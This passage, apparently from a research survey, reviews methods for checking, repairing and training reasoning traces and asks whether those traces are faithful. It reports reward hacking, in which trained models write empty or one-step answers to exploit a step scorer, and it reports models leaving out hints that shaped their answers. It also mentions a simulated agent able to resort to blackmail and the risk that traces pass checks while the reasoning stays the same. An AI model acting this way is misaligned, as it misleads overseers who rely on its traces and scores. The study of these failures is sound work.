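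On mazes, maps and code, best-of-4 gained almost nothing over a single trace. Either the four traces tended to share the same mistake or the critic couldn't identify the correct one, and the figures don't show which. On ZebraLogic, the same model solves 95.5% of the puzzles when it just writes a trace, so tree search probably did so badly there because its settings didn't suit the puzzle.

These results don't show how interwhen compares with a trained scorer, because the critic in best-of-4 had no special training. The exact checkers also help interwhen a great deal. Without a language model, a program with the full grid could find the path through a maze, and a solver with all the clues could solve a ZebraLogic puzzle. The programming tasks are more informative in this respect, because a compiler can reject code but can't write it.

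### The same checkers for both sides

A fairer comparison gives generate-and-test the same checkers as interwhen. In generate-and-test, the model writes a complete solution, the checkers test the final answer, and the model starts again if they reject it. Interwhen checks the trace as well as the answer and also restarts after a failure. Both methods get up to four attempts.

| | Checks on the answer only | Checks during the trace |
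|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 99.5 (1.1×) | 99.5 (0.7×) |
| Maze | 88.8 (1.0×) | 97.9 (1.3×) |
| SpatialMap | 74.8 (1.0×) | 85.3 (1.5×) |
| ZebraLogic | 99.5 (1.1×) | 99.9 (1.1×) |
| ZebraLogic, largest puzzles | 97.4 (1.4×) | 99.5 (1.2×) |
| Verina, code | 64.0 (2.2×) | 76.5 (2.3×) |
| Verina, specifications | 33.3 (2.7×) | 42.3 (2.8×) |

On Maze and SpatialMap, the baseline used almost exactly as many tokens as a single trace, so it hardly ever retried, probably because an answer such as "three right turns" contains no moves for the checker to test. The nine-point gap on Maze therefore shows that some errors can be detected only in the steps, but it is weak evidence about efficiency. A baseline that ran the move checker on each finished trace and started again if it found an error would show how much interwhen gains by intervening early, but Bhat and colleagues did not test one.

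The baseline did retry on the programming tasks, because the compiler can test finished code. Both methods used similar numbers of tokens on these tasks, but interwhen solved 12.5 percentage points more of the coding problems. Part of this lead may come from the error messages and syntax advice interwhen gives the model, since the baseline seems to start each attempt from scratch. The results on the largest ZebraLogic puzzles fit the model of compute use best, with interwhen reaching higher accuracy with fewer tokens.

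Bhat and colleagues measured the effect of the feedback itself by replaying saved maze traces with and without it and asking the model for its answer at that point. The first piece of feedback raised the average probability of the right option from 0.40 to 0.88. Later feedback added less, partly because the model was already more likely to be right.

The checker may account for little of the token savings on the Game of 24. In a separate experiment, the system used no external check and stopped a trace once the model had repeated the same answer a set number of times. This cut tokens by 32% on the Game of 24 and on Maze, and by 55% on Verina specifications, without lowering accuracy. The researchers chose the number of repetitions using the same problems, so the savings would probably be smaller on new ones. Still, the results show that a single trace run to its natural end is a weak baseline,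 because it uses many more tokens than it needs.

A checker can also substitute for a model that uses more compute. On the largest ZebraLogic puzzles, interwhen raised the score of a Qwen3 version without a separate thinking phase from 69.8% to 90.6%, while the reasoning version scored 79.2% without interwhen. With a weaker model, though, retries use many more tokens. With Gemma, interwhen reached 38.1% on Verina specifications with four attempts, but used 5.2 times the tokens of a single trace. Best-of-4 reached 23.3% using 4.0 times the tokens.

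### Rejecting single steps in contest mathematics

Contest mathematics has no comparable set of exact rules, so Xiong and colleagues' Self-Step Rejection relies on its learned gate. The gate is a small set of extra weights for the generator, which the system switches on only for scoring. The generator then takes the problem, the prefix and the candidate step as input, and the score is the probability it gives to a plus sign rather than a minus sign.

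The gate is thus a learned scorer of steps, much like a process reward model built into the generator. It applies no written rule and gives the generator no explanation when a step fails.

After training on the accept and reject labels described earlier, the gate goes through a second stage. The system attempts each training problem eight times, with some randomness in the gate's decisions. Each attempt $e$ has a reward $R_e$ of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and training weights its decisions by

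$$A_e = R_e - \bar{R}$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average reward of the eight attempts. If two of the eight are correct, the decisions in those two get a weight of 0.75 and become more likely, while the rest get −0.25 and become less likely. Because the reward depends only on the answer, this stage would also reinforce traces like C.

Xiong and colleagues tested the method on 293 problems from five sets of competition questions. The table shows the average accuracy over the five sets, in percent, and the number of generated tokens relative to a single trace.

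| | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single trace | 54.5 | 25.1 | 56.7 |
| Majority vote, 8 traces | 62.4 (8.1×) | 30.2 (8.1×) | 70.6 (7.3×) |
| Majority vote with early stopping | 63.2 (4.5×) | 28.5 (6.2×) | 70.1 (4.7×) |
| Best of 8, outcome reward model | 61.3 (8.1×) | 32.5 (8.1×) | 67.7 (7.3×) |
| Best of 8, process reward model | 54.6 (8.1×) | 24.2 (8.1×) | 58.1 (7.3×) |
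| Generator picks the most consistent of 8 | 65.1 (8.2×) | 13.6 (8.3×) | 70.5 (7.4×) |
| Random step rejection | 54.5 (1.1×) | 20.9 (1.3×) | 60.3 (1.1×) |
| Step rejection, external scorer | 56.2 (1.1×) | 24.8 (1.1×) | 56.3 (1.1×) |
| Self-Step Rejection | 64.6 (1.2×) | 30.5 (1.4×) | 66.8 (1.3×) |

With Qwen3-14B, step rejection was about as accurate as the best whole-trace method and used roughly a seventh of the tokens. Their scores differed by half a point, which is less than the 0.67 points by which one AIME problem changes the average. With gpt-oss-20b, majority voting was almost four points more accurate than step rejection but used nearly six times as many tokens.

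With gpt-oss-20b, voting did better on the easier of two olympiad sets, reaching 93.0% compared with 81.7% for step rejection and 79.0% for a single trace. On the harder set, step rejection led by 45.7% to 37.0%. Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one, which is less likely on hard problems. With Qwen3-14B, step rejection was slightly ahead on both sets.

Using the process reward model to select among eight traces added almost nothing for Qwen3-14B, despite taking eight times the tokens. Perhaps its training on short, orderly solutions did not prepare it for long traces with backtracking. This result covers only one scorer, and the outcome reward model did much better on the same traces.

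Training the gate also mattered more than simply rejecting steps. With Qwen3-14B, rejecting steps at random did not improve accuracy, and using an external scorer improved it by only 1.7 points. With gpt-oss-20b, random rejection gained 3.6 points, so part of the gate's 10.1-point gain may come from resampling itself or from noise. For Qwen3-14B, accuracy fell from 64.6% to 60.0% without the second training stage, and to 58.5% without training on pairs of steps from the same prefix.

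These results fall far short of what the compute model predicts. With the gate, Qwen3-14B wrote an average of 8.8 accepted steps per problem. If every problem were equally hard and every bad step fatal, a success rate of 54.5% would imply that each step is good with probability $q = 0.545^{1/8.8}$, or 0.93. Perfect resampling would then solve every problem with 7% more tokens, but the real system solved 64.6% with 21% more. The gate misses bad steps, and on some problems the model probably cannot produce a good step.

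Xiong and colleagues also varied the length of a step. Accuracy stayed close to 64% for steps of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens and fell to 62.2% at 8,192, as one would expect if long steps delay the intervention. With steps of 256 or 512 tokens, the gate gave no gain over a single trace, although the model of compute use favours short steps. Short steps require more frequent decisions, which explains the extra compute but not the loss of accuracy. Accuracy may fall because a short step gives the gate too little text to judge.

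The token counts understate the compute the gate uses, because the model has to read every candidate as well as write it. Using the rule of two operations per parameter per token, step rejection with Qwen3-14B takes about 2.4 times as many operations as a single trace. But the measured time rose by only 16%, because reading is much faster than writing.

The comparison also doesn't cover budgets between about two and four times the tokens of a single trace. A vote over three traces might provide much of the benefit of a vote over eight, and a vote over several gated traces might beat both.

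### Combining step selection with voting

Fadeeva and colleagues do combine the two, in a method that writes five traces, filters their steps, and takes a majority vote on the answer. Two learned scorers rate each candidate step, one for correctness ($V$) and one for value ($Q$, the chance of reaching the right answer). The system accepts the step with probability

$$w = (VQ)^{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much it trusts the scorers. If it rejects five candidates in a row, it picks one of them at random, favouring those with a high $w$.

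In the kinship puzzle, suppose the generator proposes "mother" and "aunt" equally often, with $VQ = 0.81$ for "mother" and 0.2 for "aunt". With $\alpha = 1$, a fifth of the accepted steps are still "aunt", and the system draws an average of 1.9 proposals per step. With $\alpha = 5$, fewer than one in a thousand accepted steps is "aunt", but the system draws an average of 3.5 proposals per step and rejects all five proposals 38% of the time.

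Accepting steps at random keeps the traces more varied than beam search does. In theory, if $\alpha = 1$, the scorers are perfect, and the system never runs out of proposals, the accepted traces have the same distribution as the generator's correct traces. In the experiments, the system ran out on 46% of steps with $\alpha = 1$ and 71% with $\alpha = 20$. The paper describes this as relatively infrequent, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

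The main experiment used the 1.5-billion-parameter generator and scorers based on the 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy is an average over five benchmarks in mathematics, science, common sense and logic, while tokens and operations are per MATH problem.

| | Accuracy | Tokens | Operations (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single trace | 47.9% | 587 | 2 |
| Majority vote, 25 traces | 56.2% | 14,778 | 45 |
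| Weighted vote, 25 traces | 59.4% | 14,791 | 253 |
| Beam search, $V$ only | 46.0% | 19,837 | 339 |
| Beam search with voting, $Q$ only | 60.7% | 12,639 | 217 |
| New method, $\alpha = 1$ | 59.5% | 10,138 | 195 |
| New method, $\alpha = 10$ | 63.1% | 15,179 | 290 |

Beam search with $V$ alone did worse than a single trace, at about 160 times the compute. One reason is that it can keep adding correct steps that don't lead to the answer. In an example from the paper, a problem defines a sequence by $x_{n+1} = 2x_n + 1$ and asks how many related numbers can be prime. Beam search kept writing out terms, as far as $x_{21}$, because each was correct and scored 1.000, and it never reached the argument about primes. A larger budget can make this worse. When the number of beams and candidates increased together, accuracy began to fall at about three of each on science questions and five of each on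 olympiad problems. Beam search remained competitive on MATH, where the problems were closer to the scorer's training data.

The new method had the highest average accuracy in the table, but plain voting used less than a sixth as many operations, so the table doesn't compare the two at equal compute. In a smaller test on 100 problems from each of three benchmarks, the new method was among the most accurate at nearly every level of compute. Voting used up to 64 traces in that test, or about 115 trillion operations at the rate in the table.

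The estimate of 290 trillion operations also assumes that the two scorers share most of their layers in a single pass. If they ran separately, they would need about 470 trillion. With 290 trillion operations, a generator as large as the scorer could write about 35 traces of the same length. Fadeeva and colleagues did not test whether using the compute this way would work better.

### Trained scorers against rule-based repair

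None of these three papers tests a trained process reward model against rule-based repair on the same tasks. Bhat and colleagues gave best-of-N an untrained critic, while the other two papers use trained scorers but no explicit rules. Interwhen gained nine points on mazes with 1.3 times as many tokens, and Self-Step Rejection gained ten points on contest problems with 1.2 times as many, but these gains don't allow an indirect comparison because the models, tasks and room for improvement differed.

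Verina's coding tasks would suit a direct test, because a scorer could be trained on the compiler's verdicts on past attempts. Bhat and colleagues point out that a process reward model could replace a checker in interwhen, so the rest of the system could stay the same. The test would have to count the scorer's operations as well as the generator's tokens. It would also have to separate the effect of the verdict from that of the feedback, since a compiler returns an error message and most scorers return only a number.

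## Does a trace that keeps the rules show reasoning that keeps them?

Scorers, checkers and repairs all work on the written trace. Suppose a model reaches "grandmother" in the kinship puzzle by a shortcut, then writes trace A to justify it. The model might have relied on the fact that puzzles with three such relations often end in a grandparent. Every step in the trace is valid, so it passes any check, even though the model didn't use those steps to find the answer.

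For some rules, it doesn't matter whether the trace reflects the model's reasoning. For example, a check on the tool call can establish whether a refund goes to the original source of payment. But a developer who takes a compliant trace as evidence of sound reasoning, or expects a repaired step to change the answer, is assuming that the answer depends on the text of the trace.

### What it means for a trace to drive the answer

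Researchers call a trace *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as a path from prompt to trace to answer and defines three conditions. A trace is *sufficient* if it determines the answer, *complete* if it captures everything in the prompt that bears on the answer, and *necessary* if changing it changes the answer. A reader can see that trace A leads to "grandmother", but can't tell from the text whether the model would have given the same answer without the trace.

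*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) similarly distinguishes two kinds of test. One compares a model's steps with the correct ones, which is roughly what rule checkers do. The other replaces a step with one that does not follow from the prompt and checks whether the answer changes. If someone changes "Ann is Carl's mother" to "Ann is Carl's aunt", a faithful model, which relies on its trace, should give the wrong answer, "great-aunt", while a model that doesn't rely on its trace should still give the correct answer, "grandmother".

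Building a model that must use its trace is difficult. *CASE* (2026) calls a process faithful if the instruction $z$ affects the answer $y$ only through the trace $x$, so that the model's probabilities factor as

$$p(x \mid z)\; p(y \mid x)$$

An ordinary model instead draws its answer from $p(y \mid z, x)$, so the answer can depend on the prompt as well as the trace. Hiding the prompt at the last stage would not fully remove this dependence, because the model computed its internal states for the trace while it could see the prompt, and those states can contain information that the words don't. Training a model to answer from the words alone can also produce poor traces, such as ones that simply reveal the answer and give a checker no steps to test.

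### What happens when someone changes a prompt or a step

Two studies from 2023 started most of this work. Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as a suggested wrong answer or an order of multiple-choice options that hinted at an answer. The models' answers shifted, but their stated reasoning did not mention the cause. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) summarises four tests in which Lanham and colleagues intervened on the trace itself. They asked for the answer before any reasoning, inserted a mistake, paraphrased the steps, or replaced the steps with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same with filler in place of the reasoning, the model probably didn't need the reasoning. The results varied widely between tasks.

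Later models still leave out influences on their answers. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that reasoning models often acknowledged a hint in fewer than 20% of the cases where they used it. It also cites a 2026 comparison of 12 open models, in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on training method than on size. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than other models, but that comparison tested only one kind of hint on one benchmark. A rule checker wouldn't detect an unacknowledged hint, because every written step can still be valid.

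In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) measured how often a false step changes the answer. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. The alterations included changed numbers, reversed conclusions, and confident assertions of a wrong answer. They collected 21,238 continuations from Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, on GSM8K, BigBench-Hard, and the multiple-choice exam questions of MMLU.

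| | Accuracy without alteration | Recovers silently | Corrects the step openly | Carries the error into the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BigBench-Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The harder the task was for the model, the more often the error reached the answer. The benchmarks also received different kinds of alteration, so Jia and Mu ran further tests to separate the effect of difficulty from that of alteration type. Changed numbers affected the answer in 64.5% of cases on the multi-step arithmetic in BigBench-Hard, 16 times the rate on GSM8K. Text alterations on GSM8K affected it in only 6.5% of cases. Within MMLU, where format and alterations were the same throughout, the rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in a set on global facts. The pattern also appeared in a Llama model.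 In a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, which had learned to check itself, errors reached the answer less often at every level of difficulty.

The last column of the table is the reliable one, since two annotators agreed in all 500 sampled cases on whether an error had carried through. The split between silent and open recovery depended heavily on the instructions given to the language model that classified the recoveries. Across four versions of those instructions, silent recoveries made up anywhere from 4% to 89% of recovered cases.

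Jia and Mu conclude that on easy tasks the model ignores its own reasoning, but their test doesn't quite show this. The model could still see the question and wrote new steps after the false one, so it could have redone the calculation in the text and relied on that. If the model reaches the right answer despite a false step, that step did not determine the answer, but the rest of the trace may still have mattered.

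They also see a dilemma for anyone who monitors traces, because easy tasks give no signal and on hard tasks the error spreads before a monitor can intervene. Hard tasks suit detect-and-repair, since errors there would otherwise carry into the answer, and a system that checks during generation can delete what followed them. This fits the results of Reason Popper-ly, where repair helped most on the longest kinship chains.

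Whether a step affects the answer may also depend on its position in the trace. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* describes a 2026 experiment in which corrupting a step stopped affecting the answer once the step was 70% to 85% of the way through the trace. If this holds generally, a repair near the end of a trace often improves the text without affecting the answer.

### When inserted text changes the outcome

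Other experiments start from an unaltered trace and steer it by editing the text as a reasoning model writes. Researchers have replaced certain phrases with a prepared sentence, inserted the same sentence at random positions, or deleted a phrase and had the model regenerate the passage until the phrase no longer appeared. One setting was a simulated scenario in which an agent could resort to blackmail, and the aim was to prevent it.

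Inserted text changed behaviour in most settings and added to the effect of a carefully optimised prompt, so the text of a trace can affect what a model does. But inserting the sentence at random generally worked better than replacing the targeted phrases, which suggests that the sentence acted as a repeated instruction and did not need to correct any particular step. This could also explain some gains from repair. When interwhen adds a checker's objection to a trace, the model could use that new information without relying on the steps before it.

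Regeneration, by contrast, had little effect. The model usually avoided the phrase within a few attempts but continued towards the same behaviour in different words. Self-Step Rejection also resamples steps, but it improved answers on contest problems, probably because its gate checks whether a step leads towards a correct answer, while a list of phrases only detects wording. In a few failures, the trace fully followed the inserted text but the final response did not.

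### Checking the computation behind a step

A more direct approach is to examine the model's internal computation. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), from researchers at Meta, does this with a method called CRV. CRV uses *transcoders*, components that re-express part of a layer's computation as a limited number of active features, to build an *attribution graph*. The graph records how strongly each feature influenced other features and the model's next token. For the step "Ann is Carl's mother", it would show which features contributed to the word "mother".

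Correct and incorrect steps left different structural patterns in these graphs, which the team used to detect errors accurately. The team also corrected faulty reasoning by changing selected transcoder features, so at least some of the patterns are part of what causes the errors. But the patterns differed between kinds of task, so a detector trained on arithmetic would probably need new training data for logic, as a learned scorer does.

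The team calls CRV a proof of concept. It requires access to a model's weights and activations, so an outside developer can't apply it to a closed model. CRV also can't establish that a trace is faithful, because it only detects errors in the computation behind a step, and a correctly computed step can still have no influence on the answer.

Jia and Mu looked for that influence in hidden states, the vectors that pass between a model's layers. They trained small classifiers (*probes*) to predict whether Gemma would recover silently, correct the step openly, or carry the error through. Accuracy was 99.9% at first, but the labels came from a keyword rule whose mistakes were related to the type of alteration. With labels from a language model, the same probe reached 75.0%, still well above the accuracy of always guessing the most common outcome.

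They then tried to change the outcome by adding the probe's direction to the hidden states. This had no effect at any layer or strength in 11,556 generations. A version with eight directions changed the outcome in about a quarter of the cases in which the error had carried through. So internal signals can predict how a model will treat a step without providing a reliable way to change that treatment. CRV's interventions were more successful, but the two results don't conflict, because CRV's interventions acted on individual features and aimed to correct errors.

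### Training a model to keep the rules

If a model learned to keep the rules, a system would not have to enforce them on every trace. The usual training method for reasoning is reinforcement learning, often in a form called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model writes a group of $G$ traces for a problem, each trace $i$ receives a reward $r_i$, and every token in the trace gets the same weight:

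$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If one trace out of eight complies and earns a reward of 1, its tokens get a weight of about 2.6 and the other traces' tokens get about −0.4. A trace with 89 good steps and one violation is penalised at every step. If no trace complies, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing.

Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, train only on the point of failure. An editor finds the first violation in a trace and replaces as little text as possible, the model continues from there, and the process repeats until the trace complies. For a prefix $s$ that ends just before a violation and a replacement $y^\star$, training minimises

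$$-\log \pi(y^\star \mid s)$$

where $\pi$ is the model's probability. The replacements averaged less than two tokens. In trace B, training would raise the probability of "mother" after "Ann is Carl's" and otherwise only keep the model close to its original behaviour.

They applied this to Qwen3-32B with the ReasonIF instructions, which concern the form of a trace, such as its language or length. Scripts located and fixed the simpler violations, and GPT-5 edited the rest. The *offline* version uses edits to the original model's traces, while the *online* version makes new edits as the model changes. In the table, the first row gives the percentage compliance with instructions from the training set, the second gives the same for three new instructions, and the last gives the percentage accuracy on olympiad problems without any such instruction.

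| | Untrained | Imitating whole edited traces | Imitating GPT-5 | GRPO | Offline edits | Online edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained instructions | 13 | 40 | 92 | 64 | 87 | **97** |
| New instructions | 2 | 5 | 63 | 30 | **68** | 34 |
| Olympiad problems | 61 | 61 | 43 | 60 | 57 | 59 |

The second and fifth columns use the same edited traces, so the difference between 40% and 87% comes from where the training signal is applied. The model trained with GRPO never learned to follow the JSON instruction. The untrained model never followed it either, so there was probably no successful trace to reward. Imitating GPT-5 gave high compliance but lowered the score on the olympiad problems by 18 points, perhaps because GPT-5's style of reasoning displaced the one Qwen3 relied on.

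These instructions concern only the surface of a trace. Yakovleva and colleagues therefore also taught the model a more substantive procedure, in which it writes a draft, reviews it against a constraint on the answer (such as a forbidden word), and revises it if the review finds a violation. The editor corrected the content of the reviews as well as their format. After training, the model followed the procedure in 92% of responses, and its accuracy on prompts with a single constraint of a type it had trained on rose from 85% to 96%. Training alone accounted for about four points of this gain, and using the procedure for about seven. Accuracy on other types of constraint fell from 93% to 91%.

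The model missed most violations when it reviewed its drafts. Of 631 drafts that broke a constraint, it flagged and revised only 18%, and 62% of those revisions succeeded, so it fixed about one faulty draft in nine. A rule that requires a review would still pass nearly all of these traces.

### Using the model's internal beliefs to choose the edit

*EDIT* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines local edits with a signal from inside the model. The task is to grade exam answers by a mark scheme, and each step should apply a criterion to something the student wrote. After each step $k$, *EDIT* appends the opening of the final verdict and reads the probability the model gives to each possible mark. The model's expected mark $\hat m_k$ is the average of the marks, weighted by these probabilities.

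In a trace that ends in a wrong mark, they look for the steps that moved the expected mark furthest from the true one, $m^*$. They also measure how much harder a step becomes to predict when the mark scheme or the student's answer is hidden, as a sign of whether the step used them. The model then rewrites the selected step using a checklist, and the new version becomes training data if at least one continuation reaches the right mark. Like hard rollout labels, this filter can accept a bad step because of one lucky continuation.

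A stage of reinforcement learning follows. To a reward for marks close to the true one, it adds a penalty for large detours:

$$r_{\text{shape}} = -\frac{1}{M\,T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\max\bigl(0,\ |\hat m_k - m^*| - \beta\bigr)$$

where $M$ is the maximum mark, $T$ the number of steps and $\beta$ the tolerated deviation. For a four-mark question with a true mark of 3, expected marks of 3.2, 1.4 and 2.9 after three steps, and a tolerance of one mark, only the second step counts. Its excess is 0.6, which gives a penalty of 0.05.

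On a public set of Chinese history, geography and physics answers, the untrained Qwen3-8B model's average agreement with the true marks was 0.727, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. GRPO with a reward for the final mark lowered this to 0.689. Local edits raised it to 0.781, and the penalty stage to 0.794. Two of the subjects had 30 or fewer test answers each, but the improvement over the untrained model was also statistically significant across all 37 test questions.

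In principle, the penalty could favour traces that have less influence on the result. It applies to a model that works its way from a poor first impression to the right mark, but not to one that settles on the right mark in its first step and then writes a justification.

### Step scores as training rewards

A developer can reward each step with a process reward model instead of supplying corrections. Gadetsky and colleagues compared two such reward models on three small Qwen models. Both reward models used the same language model and the same traces from PRM800K, but one was trained on the human step labels and the other on the language model's own probabilities. The reward for a trace was approximately its lowest step score. The table gives average accuracy in percent on three sets of mathematics problems.

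| | Reward for correct answers only | Supervised step scores | Unsupervised step scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7 | collapsed | 48.6* |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6 | collapsed | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2 | 45.8* | 47.3 |

\* Last saved version before the model began to exploit the scorer in at least one run.

With the supervised scorer, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed within 50 training steps, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model after several hundred. Both ended up writing empty or nearly empty responses, which the scorer rated at about 0.65. Adding a reward for correct answers on 10% of the problems did not prevent this, and the smallest model collapsed earlier with this reward. The same over-optimisation occurs in best-of-N, but here training changes the generator itself, so drawing fewer samples afterwards would not undo it.

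The unsupervised scorer lasted longer before a model exploited it. Neither of the Math models did so during training, but Qwen2.5-7B did after about 100 training steps, by writing one correct opening step and stopping. When asked for the sum of the solutions of $|2n-7|=3$, it explained that there are two cases, then stopped, and received a score of 0.99.

To find out why the two scorers failed differently, the team trained a third scorer with the supervised method on the unsupervised scorer's labels. The empty responses disappeared, and the model instead put its whole solution into one long step. The labels seem to determine how a model exploits the scorer. In all three cases the model wrote fewer steps. This is a natural way to raise a reward based on the lowest step score, because an extra step can lower that score but never raise it.

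Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, tried several designs for step rewards, but none gave a useful signal on either of their two sets of puzzles. They trained models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters. The puzzles had up to 15 steps, and half the puzzles had no valid solution. In one set, the model had to work out the price of a dish through a chain of equations. The team varied how they divided traces into steps and how they combined step and answer rewards. They took step scores from a language model, from the model's uncertainty, or from a rule that compared intermediate values with the correct ones.

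The rule-based version resembles an explicit checker, so errors in a learned scorer can't explain its failure. The models may have been too weak, since they solved almost none of the answerable price puzzles before training. The paper gives no figures for these attempts, so the cause is hard to judge.

Adding a correct trace to each group of sampled ones helped. With GRPO alone, all three models learned to answer "unknown" to every price puzzle, which is right half the time. With the added trace, their accuracy was 61%, 66% and 99%. Starting with easier puzzles worked better than adding a trace for all three models on the logic set and for one on the price puzzles, although Liu, Dhole and colleagues say their method consistently outperformed the alternatives. Like the local edits, an added trace gives the model text to learn from, which a score cannot do.

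### Should training reward the trace at all?

The best argument for training on steps is that training on answers alone also shapes the steps, without checking whether they are correct. A reward for correct answers reinforces trace C, which contains a false step, as much as trace A. Local edits can correct that step without penalising the rest of the trace, and they raised compliance far more than GRPO did, with little loss elsewhere. The grading results and the unsupervised scorer's gains over answer-only rewards suggest that training on steps can also improve answers. The effect isn't always large, and VeriCoT's second round of fine-tuning barely changed accuracy.

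The argument against rewarding a model for acceptable-looking steps in training is that the model may learn to write steps that pass the check while its reasoning stays the same. Without that reward, an acceptable trace is some evidence about the reasoning. OpenAI states in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that it hides the chain of thought from automated graders during training.

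A hypothetical calculation shows where the two sides differ. Suppose a model's reasoning keeps a rule half the time, and the text looks compliant in 95% of those cases and in 20% of the others. The probability that a compliant-looking trace reflects compliant reasoning is then 83%. If training changes only the text, raising those rates to 99% and 90%, the probability falls to 52%, so the check is almost useless. If the same training also makes the reasoning comply 80% of the time, the probability is 81%. A compliant-looking trace is then about as trustworthy as before, but mainly because the model is better, and the check misses 90% of the remaining failures.

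Most of the experiments don't show which of these cases applies. Step rewards can destroy a trace's value as evidence, as happened with Gadetsky and colleagues' models, which produced empty traces or one long block that left little to check. Those failures were obvious from the length of the output, but plausible steps with no bearing on the answer would be much harder to notice. Hiding the trace from graders removes the direct pressure to write such steps, but it also gives up a way to teach models rules that they otherwise often ignore.

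The concern is weaker when the text itself is the goal. If a user wants the reasoning in Chinese, a trace in Chinese is enough. The concern is strongest for rules about inference, where readers use the trace as evidence of reasoning they can't see. Detect-and-repair raises the same issue without any training. Every trace it returns passes the checks, so readers can learn little from the final text about whether the model's first attempt would have passed.

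To test a model's behaviour rather than its wording, a developer can change a rule of inference and check whether the answer changes accordingly. Wu and colleagues did this by editing the mark scheme in controlled ways. The model trained on local edits responded to the changes more than any other system they tested, and the version with the additional reward stage kept most of this responsiveness. The result suggests that training on steps can make a model depend more on the rule it is supposed to apply, but it does not establish that the rule affects the answer through the written steps.
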